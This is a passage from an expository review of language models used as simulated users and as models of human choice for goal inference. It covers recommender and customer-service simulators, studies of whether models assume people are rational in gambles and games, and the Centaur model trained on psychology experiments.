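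High accuracy doesn't make the simulator a good likelihood model. Wei and colleagues sampled five answers per case and counted how many matched the real choice. As with the life stories in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study, always picking the most popular option scores better than reproducing how often people choose each one, so the measure favors overconfident simulators. Discarding every choice that the models couldn't explain probably also makes the simulator more overconfident, since some of those choices reflected real but unusual preferences.

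The simulator did help train recommenders. When Wei and colleagues added its choices to the training data of one film recommender, the share of real choices that appeared in the top five recommendations rose from 5.2% to 6.1%. Adding choices simulated by the original Llama instead raised it to 5.6%. But the fine-tuned simulator had learned from real choices that the researchers withheld from the recommender, so some of its advantage may come from that extra data.

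### Improvised personas and explicit preferences

Many conversational simulators consist of a single prompt that tells a language model to act as a described person. The model has to invent whatever the description leaves out. If the prompt says only that Ms. Guzman is a picky film viewer, it doesn't determine whether she likes subtitles, and the model may answer differently in two conversations. A researcher testing goal inference then has no true preference to compare with the inferred one.

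The alternative is to write down what the user wants. Bernard and Balog represent this as constraints, requests and a target. For example, a listener wants a pop song by Pharrell Williams (the constraints), would like to know when it came out (the request), and is looking for "Happy" (the target). Their toolkit can put this information in a language model's prompt, or give it to a program that decides what the user reveals next and uses the model only for the wording. The second design resembles CLIPS, where a planner determined the request and a language model handled the phrasing.

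Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, restrict the simulated user even more. It reveals a preference only if the assistant asks about it or violates it. If the assistant asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment. This prevents the user from giving away too much and makes it easy to count wrong assumptions and pointless questions. But Dutta and colleagues say they aren't trying to imitate real users, so their simulator would make a poor likelihood model for real conversations.

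In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each simulated user a fixed background, along with goals, trust and patience that change during the conversation. They also test whether simulated users give in to manipulation such as false urgency. On their measure of vulnerability, where lower is better, a small Qwen3 model scored 86.4 without reasoning and 31.4 with it, while their largest trained simulator scored 4.5. A simulator that gives in immediately is unrealistic, but real shoppers sometimes fall for false urgency, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the most realistic.

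### Popular films and leaked titles

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated film viewers with data from real ones. The simulated viewers kept mentioning the same popular films. The entropy of the films mentioned was 11.73 for Reddit users and 4.78 for GPT-4 when its prompt contained only a person's title and surname. If these figures are in bits, the Reddit users' mentions were as varied as random picks from about 3,400 films, while GPT-4's were as varied as random picks from about 27. GPT-4's entropy rose to 9.50 when the prompt included films that a real user had mentioned.

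The simulated viewers were also too easy to please. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 of them whether they had liked each of 200 well-known films. With text-davinci-003, every answer was yes. Such a simulator is useless for inferring a person's taste, because a "yes" is equally likely whatever that taste is. With GPT-4, the simulated viewers' approval correlated with real ratings at only 0.24, but this rose to 0.75 when the prompts said how picky each viewer was. These correlations measure average opinion, so they don't show that the model can predict what a particular kind of viewer likes.

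Another problem is that a simulator can give away the answer. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, examined iEvaLM, an evaluation method whose simulated user knows the title of the film that the recommender has to find. Sometimes the user simply said the title. In other cases, the title was already in the human conversation that the simulation continued. The table shows how often the right film was the recommender's first choice on ReDial, a set of film conversations, before and after Zhu and colleagues removed successes that involved a leak:

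| Recommender | All conversations | Without leaked successes |
|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| BARCOR | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| UniCRS | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT | 22.0% | 4.4% |

The corrected figures are probably too low, because Zhu and colleagues removed leaked successes but apparently kept leaked failures. Even so, leaks clearly inflated the scores, and they helped some recommenders much more than others. To prevent leaks, Zhu and colleagues told the simulator only the film's attributes until the recommender found the film, which nearly eliminated leaks from the user's replies. However, *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists excessive acceptance and verbatim copying from the profile among the main faults of prompted simulators.

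### Customers who are too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent comparison of simulated users with people, in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and almost none were short. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained.

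The participants were role-playing, so real customers might be even less cooperative. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated users can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar retail tasks. Simulated users overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A designer therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

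In search, a simulator's errors can hide the failures that a test should find. *AutoSim* (2026) examined a set of search conversations in which real users' queries found nothing relevant in 86% of turns. On those turns, queries from an ordinary prompted simulator found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for a simulator trained to behave more like the users. One likely reason is that a language model can draw on knowledge that the user lacks. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warned that a language model might simulate a "superuser".

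However, the choice of simulator in *AutoSim* didn't change which search systems ranked best. So simulators may still be useful for comparing systems even when their absolute scores are wrong, as long as nothing like a leaked title favors one system. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full comparison in simulation, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a stricter check of simulators. Real shoppers talked to either a good or a deliberately bad recommender and rated their satisfaction. Researchers can use these data to test whether a simulator reacts to bad service as people do. This matters because designers most need simulators to predict reactions to systems nobody has used yet.

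### When similar models play both roles

As in the tests of GOOD and BED-LLM, an assistant's likelihoods may fit a simulated user only because a similar language model plays the user. If those likelihoods are wrong for real users, the assistant can't detect this through its choice of questions, because it uses the same likelihoods to predict the answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of shoppers have a nut allergy. Simulated shoppers with the allergy mention it 95% of the time because it is in their profiles, while real shoppers with the allergy mention it 40% of the time. If a shopper says nothing about allergies, the probability that she has a nut allergy is 0.6% in the simulation and 6.3% in reality. An assistant trained on simulated shoppers would learn that asking about allergies wastes time, and a test with more simulated shoppers would seem to confirm this.

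The evidence that simulated users inflate scores is that scores fall when the users become more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Naous and colleagues trained user models on real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with them. None of the comparisons with people isolates how much of the inflation comes from using similar models.

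But an assistant can also score lower because the simulator imitates users poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the assistant did worse with all four specialized simulators than with people. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simulators' trouble following instructions. Researchers therefore need to compare a simulator with people before they treat a harder test as more realistic.

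Repeating a test with different simulators is an easier check. In *FIGS* (2026), an evaluation of how assistants handle emotional conversations, changing the simulator barely affected the measured rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the rate of another failure rose steadily as the simulator got stronger. Agreement between simulators is only limited evidence that a result is right, because they may all misrepresent people in the same way.

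### Preferences that form during the conversation

A simulated user may talk exactly like a customer but have the wrong kind of goal. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object that most simulated users already know everything they want, so an assistant only has to ask. Someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. If so, she has no preference about it for an assistant to infer, and asking her won't give her one.

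Their model, CoPref, therefore keeps track of which features the shopper has an opinion about. It divides features into three kinds, using a distinction from economics:

- She can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when asked.
- She has to see examples before she can judge an "experience" feature.
- She needs an explanation before she can judge a "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics.

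In a study with 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. This supports the claim that people often can't state a preference straight away, but it doesn't show that the preferences they then typed were stable or would have influenced a purchase.

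Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers based on real records of clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, the last one the real person bought or rated highly. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences in advance, but only 27.6% in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference and 27.7% with CoPref shoppers. The assistants rarely volunteered technical explanations, so the shoppers never learned about the features that required them.

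Some of the drop probably comes from how the benchmark classifies features. It infers the categories from each person's past choices, and for all 100 readers it classifies a book's author as a feature that needs an explanation, though most readers can name an author they like. It is also set up as if none of the 100 film viewers could say, without seeing an example, whether they want martial arts in a film.

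The language model gpt-oss-120b both simulated the shoppers and was tested as an assistant. It had no obvious advantage and scored lowest of the five models for clothes. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from using the same model in both roles, because CoPref's explicit preferences leave the shopper model little room to improvise.

For goal inference, CoPref changes the likelihood. If a shopper doesn't mention the width of her boots, an observer who assumes she knows what she wants will conclude that width doesn't matter to her. An observer who allows for inexperience has to consider that she may not have thought about it, so the likelihood must depend on both her goal and what she has learned so far:

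P(reply | goal, features she has considered)

However, CoPref keeps a fixed hidden goal. The target item determines what the shopper will prefer about each feature, and the conversation only makes her aware of it. Real preferences may depend on the conversation. A shopper may end up wanting different things depending on whether the assistant shows her light boots or sturdy ones, and the assistant could not have inferred at the start which she would want. CoPref also assumes that one example or explanation is enough and that shoppers never change their minds.

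A simulator could drop these assumptions by giving the shopper a probability of changing her preferences after each message. Researchers would then need data on how real people change their minds, which a log of final purchases doesn't contain. Some evidence suggests that even a simplified model of this process helps. Saracay and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on simulated users whose preferences form a hierarchy, and that real users were more satisfied with the results.

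## Gambles and candies: do language models assume that people are rational?

A simulated shopper's choices are hard to check because nobody knows exactly how much a real shopper values a wider boot. Choices between gambles are easier to check because the prizes and probabilities are stated, so a researcher can calculate which option pays more on average. Psychologists have also recorded how people choose in thousands of these problems. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used these records to test forward modeling and an experiment with bags of candy to test inverse modeling.

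### Predicting choices between gambles

The gambles come from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems with answers from at least 15 people each. A typical problem offers two gambling machines. One might pay $5 for certain and the other $12 with a probability of 50%. The classic rule for such problems is to choose the higher expected value:

Expected value = the sum over outcomes of probability × payoff

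Here the second machine has the higher expected value, $6 against $5. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave people feedback. They asked five language models from spring 2024 which machine a person would choose. They tested Claude 3 Opus only with chain of thought, and the other four both with and without it. The table shows how the predictions correlated with people's choices and with the expected-value rule.

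| Model | People, no reasoning | People, chain of thought | Expected value, no reasoning | Expected value, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's own choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. GPT-4o with chain of thought predicted that people would choose the higher-paying machine in about 97% of the problems. The 0.48 appears to be based on the majority's choice in each problem, which would mean that the majority chose the higher-paying machine about 74% of the time. GPT-4o's 0.61 seems to be based on the share of people who chose each machine. The 0.48 and 0.61 therefore aren't on the same scale, and they don't show that GPT-4o predicts people's choices better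 than the simple rule of always picking the higher-paying machine.

Without chain of thought, the predictions were noisier and matched neither people's choices nor the rule closely. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 formulas from behavioral science to GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the predicted person usually weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them. Someone who ignored them would prefer a 1% chance of $100 to a certain $10, because treating both outcomes as equally likely makes the gamble look worth $50 instead of $1.

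Goal inference needs good probabilities as well as good correlations. Chain of thought raised every model's correlation with people, but for three of the four models tested both ways it also raised the mean squared error, because the reasoned predictions were all-or-nothing. The reported figures imply that the share of people choosing a given machine had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so always predicting 50% would give a mean squared error of about 0.05. The models' errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.20. Asking what percentage of people would choose each machine helped somewhat. With chain of thought, it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's error from 0.16 to 0.12 but raised the error of both Llama models.

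Descriptions of the person's age and gender barely changed the results. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason about what a monkey would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with people's choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles. The monkey predictions were closer to real people's choices because they were less rational than the predictions for humans.

One of the paper's checks probably contains a copying error. It lists the correlation between GPT-4o's chain-of-thought predictions and expected value as about 0.54 at several temperatures, whereas the main result is 0.94. Two of these values are identical to those in the corresponding list for human choices. The predictions for people of different ages and genders correlated with expected value at 0.96 to 0.97.

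### Ranking choices between bags of candy

The inverse task comes from a 2017 experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between bags of candy, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked candy X. In one choice, the person takes a bag containing only X and leaves a bag with candies A and B. In another, the bag with X is the only one on offer. The first choice is better evidence that the person likes X, because they gave up two other candies for it.

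Psychologists explain such judgments with the Luce choice model, which is noisy rationality with β = 1. In this model, a bag's value is the total value of its candies. Suppose A, B, C and D are each worth 1 to the person, and X is worth either 1 or 3, with equal priors. The person takes the bag containing only X. The table shows the posterior probability that X is worth 3, for β = 1 (the Luce model) and two other values of β.

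| Bag left behind | β = 0.5 | β = 1 (Luce) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A | 59% | 64% | 66% |
| A and B | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| A, B, C and D | 67% | 85% | 98% |

A surprising choice isn't always informative about every candy in the chosen bag. If the person picks a bag with A and X over three others that hold B and X, C and X, and D and X, the choice would have a probability of only 25% if the person liked all the candies equally. But X adds the same value to every bag, so the choice reveals nothing about how much the person likes X.

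GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each language model compare all 1,081 pairs and ranked the choices by how many comparisons they won. They also replaced the candies with electric shocks. If someone chooses shock X over shocks A and B together, we learn little about X, since almost anyone would rather have one shock than two.

With chain of thought, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51. For candies, its answers without chain of thought fitted full Bayesian inference less well than they fitted a simpler rule that less probable choices reveal more about X. This rule would overestimate how much a choice among four bags reveals about X when all four contain it.

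People's rankings correlated closely with those of the rational models, at 0.98 for candies and up to 0.93 for shocks. GPT-4o's rankings were a little closer to people's than to the rational models', especially for shocks, where the correlation was 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the rational models. GPT-4o may share some of the shortcuts that people use when a problem gets harder. Jern and colleagues' results could also have been in its training data, though Liu and colleagues rewrote the task and shuffled the candies and bags to make memorized answers less useful.

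The candy rankings don't show how reliably a language model thinks people choose the better option. In the table above, the four choices are in the same order for every β, although the posterior in the last row ranges from 67% to 98%. An observer who thinks people are erratic could therefore submit the same ranking as one who thinks they are nearly perfect. The candy experiment supports the claim that GPT-4o considers people more likely to choose better options, but only the gambles provide evidence that it overestimates how consistently they do so.

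### Right about interpretation, wrong about behavior

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people interpret one another, but not how people act. Psychologists had already found the same mismatch in humans, who make irrational choices but explain other people's choices as if those were rational. Simulated people may seem lifelike partly because readers also mistakenly expect people to be rational.

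This is mostly good news for Armstrong's problem, because a model that ranks the candy choices as people do has evidently learned some of their assumptions about motives. An assistant that interprets a request as other people would is also likely to understand it, because speakers choose their words with a listener in mind.

But someone buying a raffle ticket isn't trying to communicate anything. Suppose she pays $10 for a 5% chance of winning a bicycle. An observer who assumes that she maximizes expected value will conclude that the bicycle is worth at least $200 to her. People often take risks for small chances of a gain, though, and if she treats a 5% chance like a 10% one, the purchase makes sense for a bicycle worth only $100. A human onlooker might well make the same mistake as the observer, so a language model's inference could match the onlooker's and still be wrong about the buyer.

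Assuming too much reliability also makes an observer overconfident. Suppose the woman at the fork turns left towards the coffee shop on four days and right towards the tea shop on one. With equal priors and a value gap of 1, as before, the odds that she prefers coffee are:

P(coffee) / P(tea) = exp(β × (left turns − right turns)) = exp(3β)

If her true β is 0.5, the odds that she prefers coffee are 4.5 to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.82. An observer who assumes β = 2 gets odds of 403 to 1 and a posterior above 0.99. That observer expects only about one in 400 people with this record to prefer tea, when 18% do. A robot that checks with her whenever it is less than 95% sure would ask if it used β = 0.5. If it assumed β = 2, it would bring coffee without asking, and sometimes that would be the wrong drink.

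With a longer record of choices, the second observer could notice the mistake, because she should choose her favorite 88% of the time if β = 2 but only 62% if β = 0.5. A designer using a language model's likelihoods could make a similar correction by fitting a temperature. But that doesn't work for all-or-nothing predictions like GPT-4o's, because a probability of zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the goal stays ruled out.

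### Is expected value the right standard?

Departing from expected value isn't always irrational. Most people value an extra $1,000 less when they are already rich, and someone who feels this way can reasonably take a certain $400 over a 50% chance of $1,000. Expected utility, a more general standard, allows for this by replacing each payoff with its value to the person. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people will pay only a modest sum to play, and refusing to stake something as valuable as a house is not a reasoning error.

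So some of the gap between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices may reflect sensible caution that the model missed, rather than human mistakes. The predictions are wrong either way, but a designer could correct for missing caution by changing what the modelled person values, without making that person any less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' fits, expected utility matched GPT-4 Turbo's unreasoned predictions much better than expected value did (squared errors of 0.114 and 0.161), which suggests that those predictions did allow for people not valuing every dollar equally.

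Other human choices also violate expected utility. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) retell a pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people who have just received $1,000 prefer another $500 for certain to a 50% chance of another $1,000. When they have just received $2,000, most prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to losing $500 for certain. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. No consistent way of valuing final amounts of money explains preferring the safe option in one question and the gamble in the other.

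The wording of the gamble task may also have encouraged rational predictions. Liu and colleagues' prompt describes the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that reasons step by step from this description will naturally calculate expected values. This is a fair test of a likelihood model, because goal inference also puts a goal in the prompt, but it shows only what GPT-4o predicts under that description. The results for monkeys suggest that the description matters.

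The payment rule is also odd, because a person who maximizes her expected earnings can count as irrational. According to the prompt, she receives 10% of the payoff as a bonus, or nothing if the payoff is negative. Suppose one machine pays a certain $10 and another gives an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20. The first machine has the higher expected value ($10 against $5), but its bonus is only $1.00, while the second machine's average bonus is $1.50.

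Liu and colleagues acknowledge that abstract gambles may not represent ordinary decisions. People rarely see exact probabilities before they choose lunch, and a prompt full of numbers encourages arithmetic in a way that a story about an ill office worker would not. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the choices in choices13k, so we don't know whether people would have been as far off as GPT-4o. Earlier research by Faro and Rottenstreich found that people predict others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are, but still in the right direction. When people are cautious, for instance, they predict that others will be cautious too, but less than they actually are. That is a much milder error than predicting the expected-value choice 97% of the time.

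### What newer models choose for themselves

Most later studies instead test what the language model itself would choose, whereas a likelihood model has to predict what a person would choose. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioral science tests for language models, treats these as distinct tasks. A chess champion can play well and still correctly predict that a beginner will lose her queen. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the two tasks happened to give similar results, since GPT-4o's own reasoned choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, but the results could differ for newer models.

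Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 language models with those of 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with expected-value maximization at 0.86 to 1. Leading conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, stayed below 0.5. People's choices correlated with it at 0.14, probably because the gambles resemble classic examples in which people depart from the rule. None of the leading models chose much like people, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models choose more rationally when they reason first, and that they maximize expected gains when given no other instructions.

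Ge and colleagues also fitted values of β, capped at 1,000. These values depend on the units of the payoffs, so they can't be compared with the values at the fork.

| | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past payoffs, gains | Past payoffs, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

In the columns for past payoffs, the people and models saw what each option had paid before instead of its odds. According to the fit, people choose almost at random between losses when the odds are stated, but choose as reliably between losses as between gains when they see past payoffs. A single β for "people" would be wrong in at least one of these situations. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as precise, and in a different version of their formula, risk aversion accounted for much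 of the difference between people and models.

A group can also have a low β even if each of its members chooses consistently. If half of them always take the safe option and half always gamble, a single formula fitted to the whole group makes everyone look random. An observer who used that β for one person would learn far too little from her choices. The same problem affects the 0.48 for choices13k, which mixes inconsistency with differences in taste.

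Bini and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite trend. They gave classic psychology questions to older and newer, smaller and larger models from four companies, all from 2023 and 2024. On questions about preferences, such as the pair about $1,000 and $2,000, better models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, better models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two out of ten right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

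The results on preferences are hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's near-perfect maximization, but several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Bini and colleagues' models predate the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. Bini and colleagues also used famous questions, so a better model may have remembered how people answer them. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to make this less likely. The two effects can also occur together, since Ge and colleagues found that larger models were generally closer than smaller ones to both people and expected value.

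The split between preferences and beliefs matters for inverse planning, which has to allow for a person's false beliefs as well as unusual preferences. A model that forecasts accurately might assume that people do too. Bini and colleagues didn't test this, since they asked only for the models' own answers.

### Jam as a luxury or a staple

Choices can look human for reasons that aren't. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They started from an economic theory of how context affects shopping. In a farm shop, a person may think of jam as a treat and pay more attention to quality, while in a convenience store she may think of it as a staple and pay more attention to price:

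Value of a jar = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

The theory predicts that a treat-like context makes her choose the fancy jar more often, and that it does so by making her more sensitive to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues tested both predictions on products from 20 sectors. A prompt might say that the shopper has earned a small reward, or that this is an ordinary purchase.

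Every model chose the premium product more often in the treat-like contexts than in the practical ones, on average more than twice as often. But in the ten models whose sensitivity to price and quality the researchers could measure, only 26% of the combinations of model and context changed in both of the predicted ways, while 62% changed in only one and 12% in neither.

This would be a problem for a likelihood model if its predictions about people worked the same way. It might correctly predict that a shopper buys the fancy jam in a farm shop but be wrong about how she reacts when the price rises. An observer using the model would then draw the wrong conclusion when she kept buying the jam. However, Sun and colleagues tested only the models' own choices, and they compared these with a theory and earlier human studies rather than with people answering the same questions.

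Their results also complicate the idea that newer models are simply too rational. A perfectly consistent buyer would value a given jar the same regardless of the context, yet the context strongly affected even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of four Qwen 3 models, and it increased the effect in two.

### Guessing what other people will guess

In late 2025, news reports claimed that language models overestimate human reasoning. Shah (2025), in *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds*, wrote that the models often "played too smart". The study behind the reports, *Strategizing with AI* by Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins.

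A player who expects random guesses predicts an average of 50 and picks 33. One who expects everyone else to do this picks 22, and one more step of this reasoning gives 15. If all players reason this way indefinitely, they reach 0, the Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own guess. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often stop after one or two steps.

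This game requires a prediction about people, unlike most tests of a model's own choices. A guess of 22 suggests that the player expects an average of 33. Alekseenko and colleagues repeated 16 earlier experiments with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and described the human opponents in the prompt. The models tended to pick lower numbers than people had, which is consistent with overestimating how much other players reason.

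But the study's findings are more favorable to the models than the headlines suggest. Avaz's *ChatGPT i Claude pokazuju ograničenja u razumijevanju ljudske racionalnosti* reports that the models chose numbers near zero against game theorists, where such numbers usually win, and much higher numbers against first-year students. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an experiment in which people adjusted similarly, choosing lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

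The models also failed to find the best strategy in the two-player version, which is a reason not to treat their guesses purely as predictions of how others will play. With two players, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 40, two-thirds of the average is 16.7, and 10 is closer. Zero is therefore the best choice whatever the opponent does. A player who misses this isn't choosing the best response to a prediction, so a low guess in the larger game might come from imperfect strategy rather than an expectation that the other players will reason well. Asking the models directly what average they expected would have distinguished these two explanations.

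Other studies contradict the idea that models reason too deeply in games:

- In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), simulated players took at most about one step of reasoning in the same kind of game, fewer than people in earlier experiments.
- *Not Yet* (2026) held tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. People beat the language models, whose strategies were simpler and more stereotyped.
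- *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies and found that models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. These are different tendencies, since a player who shares money with a stranger isn't maximizing her own payoff.

*Not Yet* also found that people hardly changed their strategies when they faced language models instead of other people. A behavior model that adjusts sharply to the opponent, as the models did in the guessing game, could therefore predict people's behavior accurately in one game but not in another.

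### Predictions of people after more training

The best recent evidence about how well models predict people's choices, as opposed to what the models choose themselves, comes from Psych-201, a dataset of 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of behavioral experiments. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes tests of three families of open models on this dataset. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted people's answers better than the assistants developers made from them. Training for step-by-step reasoning worsened the predictions most. The gap between base model and assistant grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

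Part of the gap could come from assistants giving overly narrow distributions, but assistants also did worse when the researchers scored only the top prediction. The researchers' explanation, which resembles Liu and colleagues' conclusion, is that post-training rewards correct answers, while human decisions often depend on shortcuts. But Psych-201 covers many kinds of task, so a lower score there doesn't prove that an assistant expects people to maximize expected value.

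These results don't fully agree with the gamble experiment either, in which chain of thought improved correlations with human choices but made the predictions more extreme. However, Liu and colleagues changed the prompt given to one model, while the Psych-201 study compared models with different training. None of these later studies repeats the gamble and candy tasks with current models, so it is uncertain whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra would still predict that people nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value, or would recognize the experiment and answer from what it has read about human biases.

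A designer who needs likelihoods for human choices still has reason to try an open-weight base model before a reasoning model, and to ask the model what share of people would choose each option instead of what one person would do. Both are easy to test against recorded choices. Training a model on such records is a more direct remedy.

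## Centaur: a language model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on records of human choices and called the result Centaur. These records come from psychology experiments, where researchers know what each participant saw, unlike most of the shopping logs used to fine-tune recommender simulators.

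### From experiments to training text

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote the experiments by hand as text. Each document contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions, everything she saw and every choice she made. In one example from their paper, lottery N pays 4 points with 80% probability and lottery U pays 3 points for certain. The next sentence records that the participant pressed U.

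Training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The model read the whole document, but its loss counted only the tokens that record a choice:

Loss = −(the average over choices of log P(choice | instructions, everything shown so far, her earlier choices))

This loss penalizes the all-or-nothing predictions that GPT-4o made about gambles. Lottery N has the higher expected value, 3.2 points against 3. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people still choose U, the certain 3 points. A model that gives U a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives each option 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. A model that predicts that almost everyone will maximize expected value, giving U a probability of only 0.03, has a loss of 2.46.

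### Centaur against cognitive models

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 hand-written models from psychology and statistics. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Hand-written model |
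|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the hand-written models. Centaur predicted choices better than the hand-written models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model for comparison.

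Some of these comparisons were easy for Centaur to win. Each hand-written model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to a participant by reading her earlier choices. For the game with three slot machines, the researchers took the parameters from a similar game with two machines, and the resulting hand-written model barely beat random guessing, which has a loss of 1.10. The original Llama is a better baseline in the unfamiliar experiments, and Centaur beat it in all of them.

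### The goal hardly ever changes

Centaur is trained to assign accurate probabilities to what a person does in a described situation, which is almost exactly what goal inference needs. If the description also stated the person's goal, its probabilities would be estimates of P(behavior | goal).

But the goal seldom varies within an experiment. Everyone who plays the slot machines reads instructions to win as many points as possible. Other experiments have other goals, such as picking the odd one out of three objects, but their tasks are different too. The training data therefore rarely include two people in the same situation who want different things.

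Suppose half the players want points and press the better machine 90% of the time, while the other half are just curious and press it 50% of the time. Players then press it 70% of the time overall, so a model that predicts 70% regardless of the stated goal is well calibrated for the group, but it can't tell the two kinds of player apart. With equal priors, one press of the better machine should raise the probability that the player wants points to 64%, but this model would leave it at 50%. Reading a player's earlier presses would help the model predict her next one, but the model still wouldn't connect either pattern of presses to a statement of what she wants.

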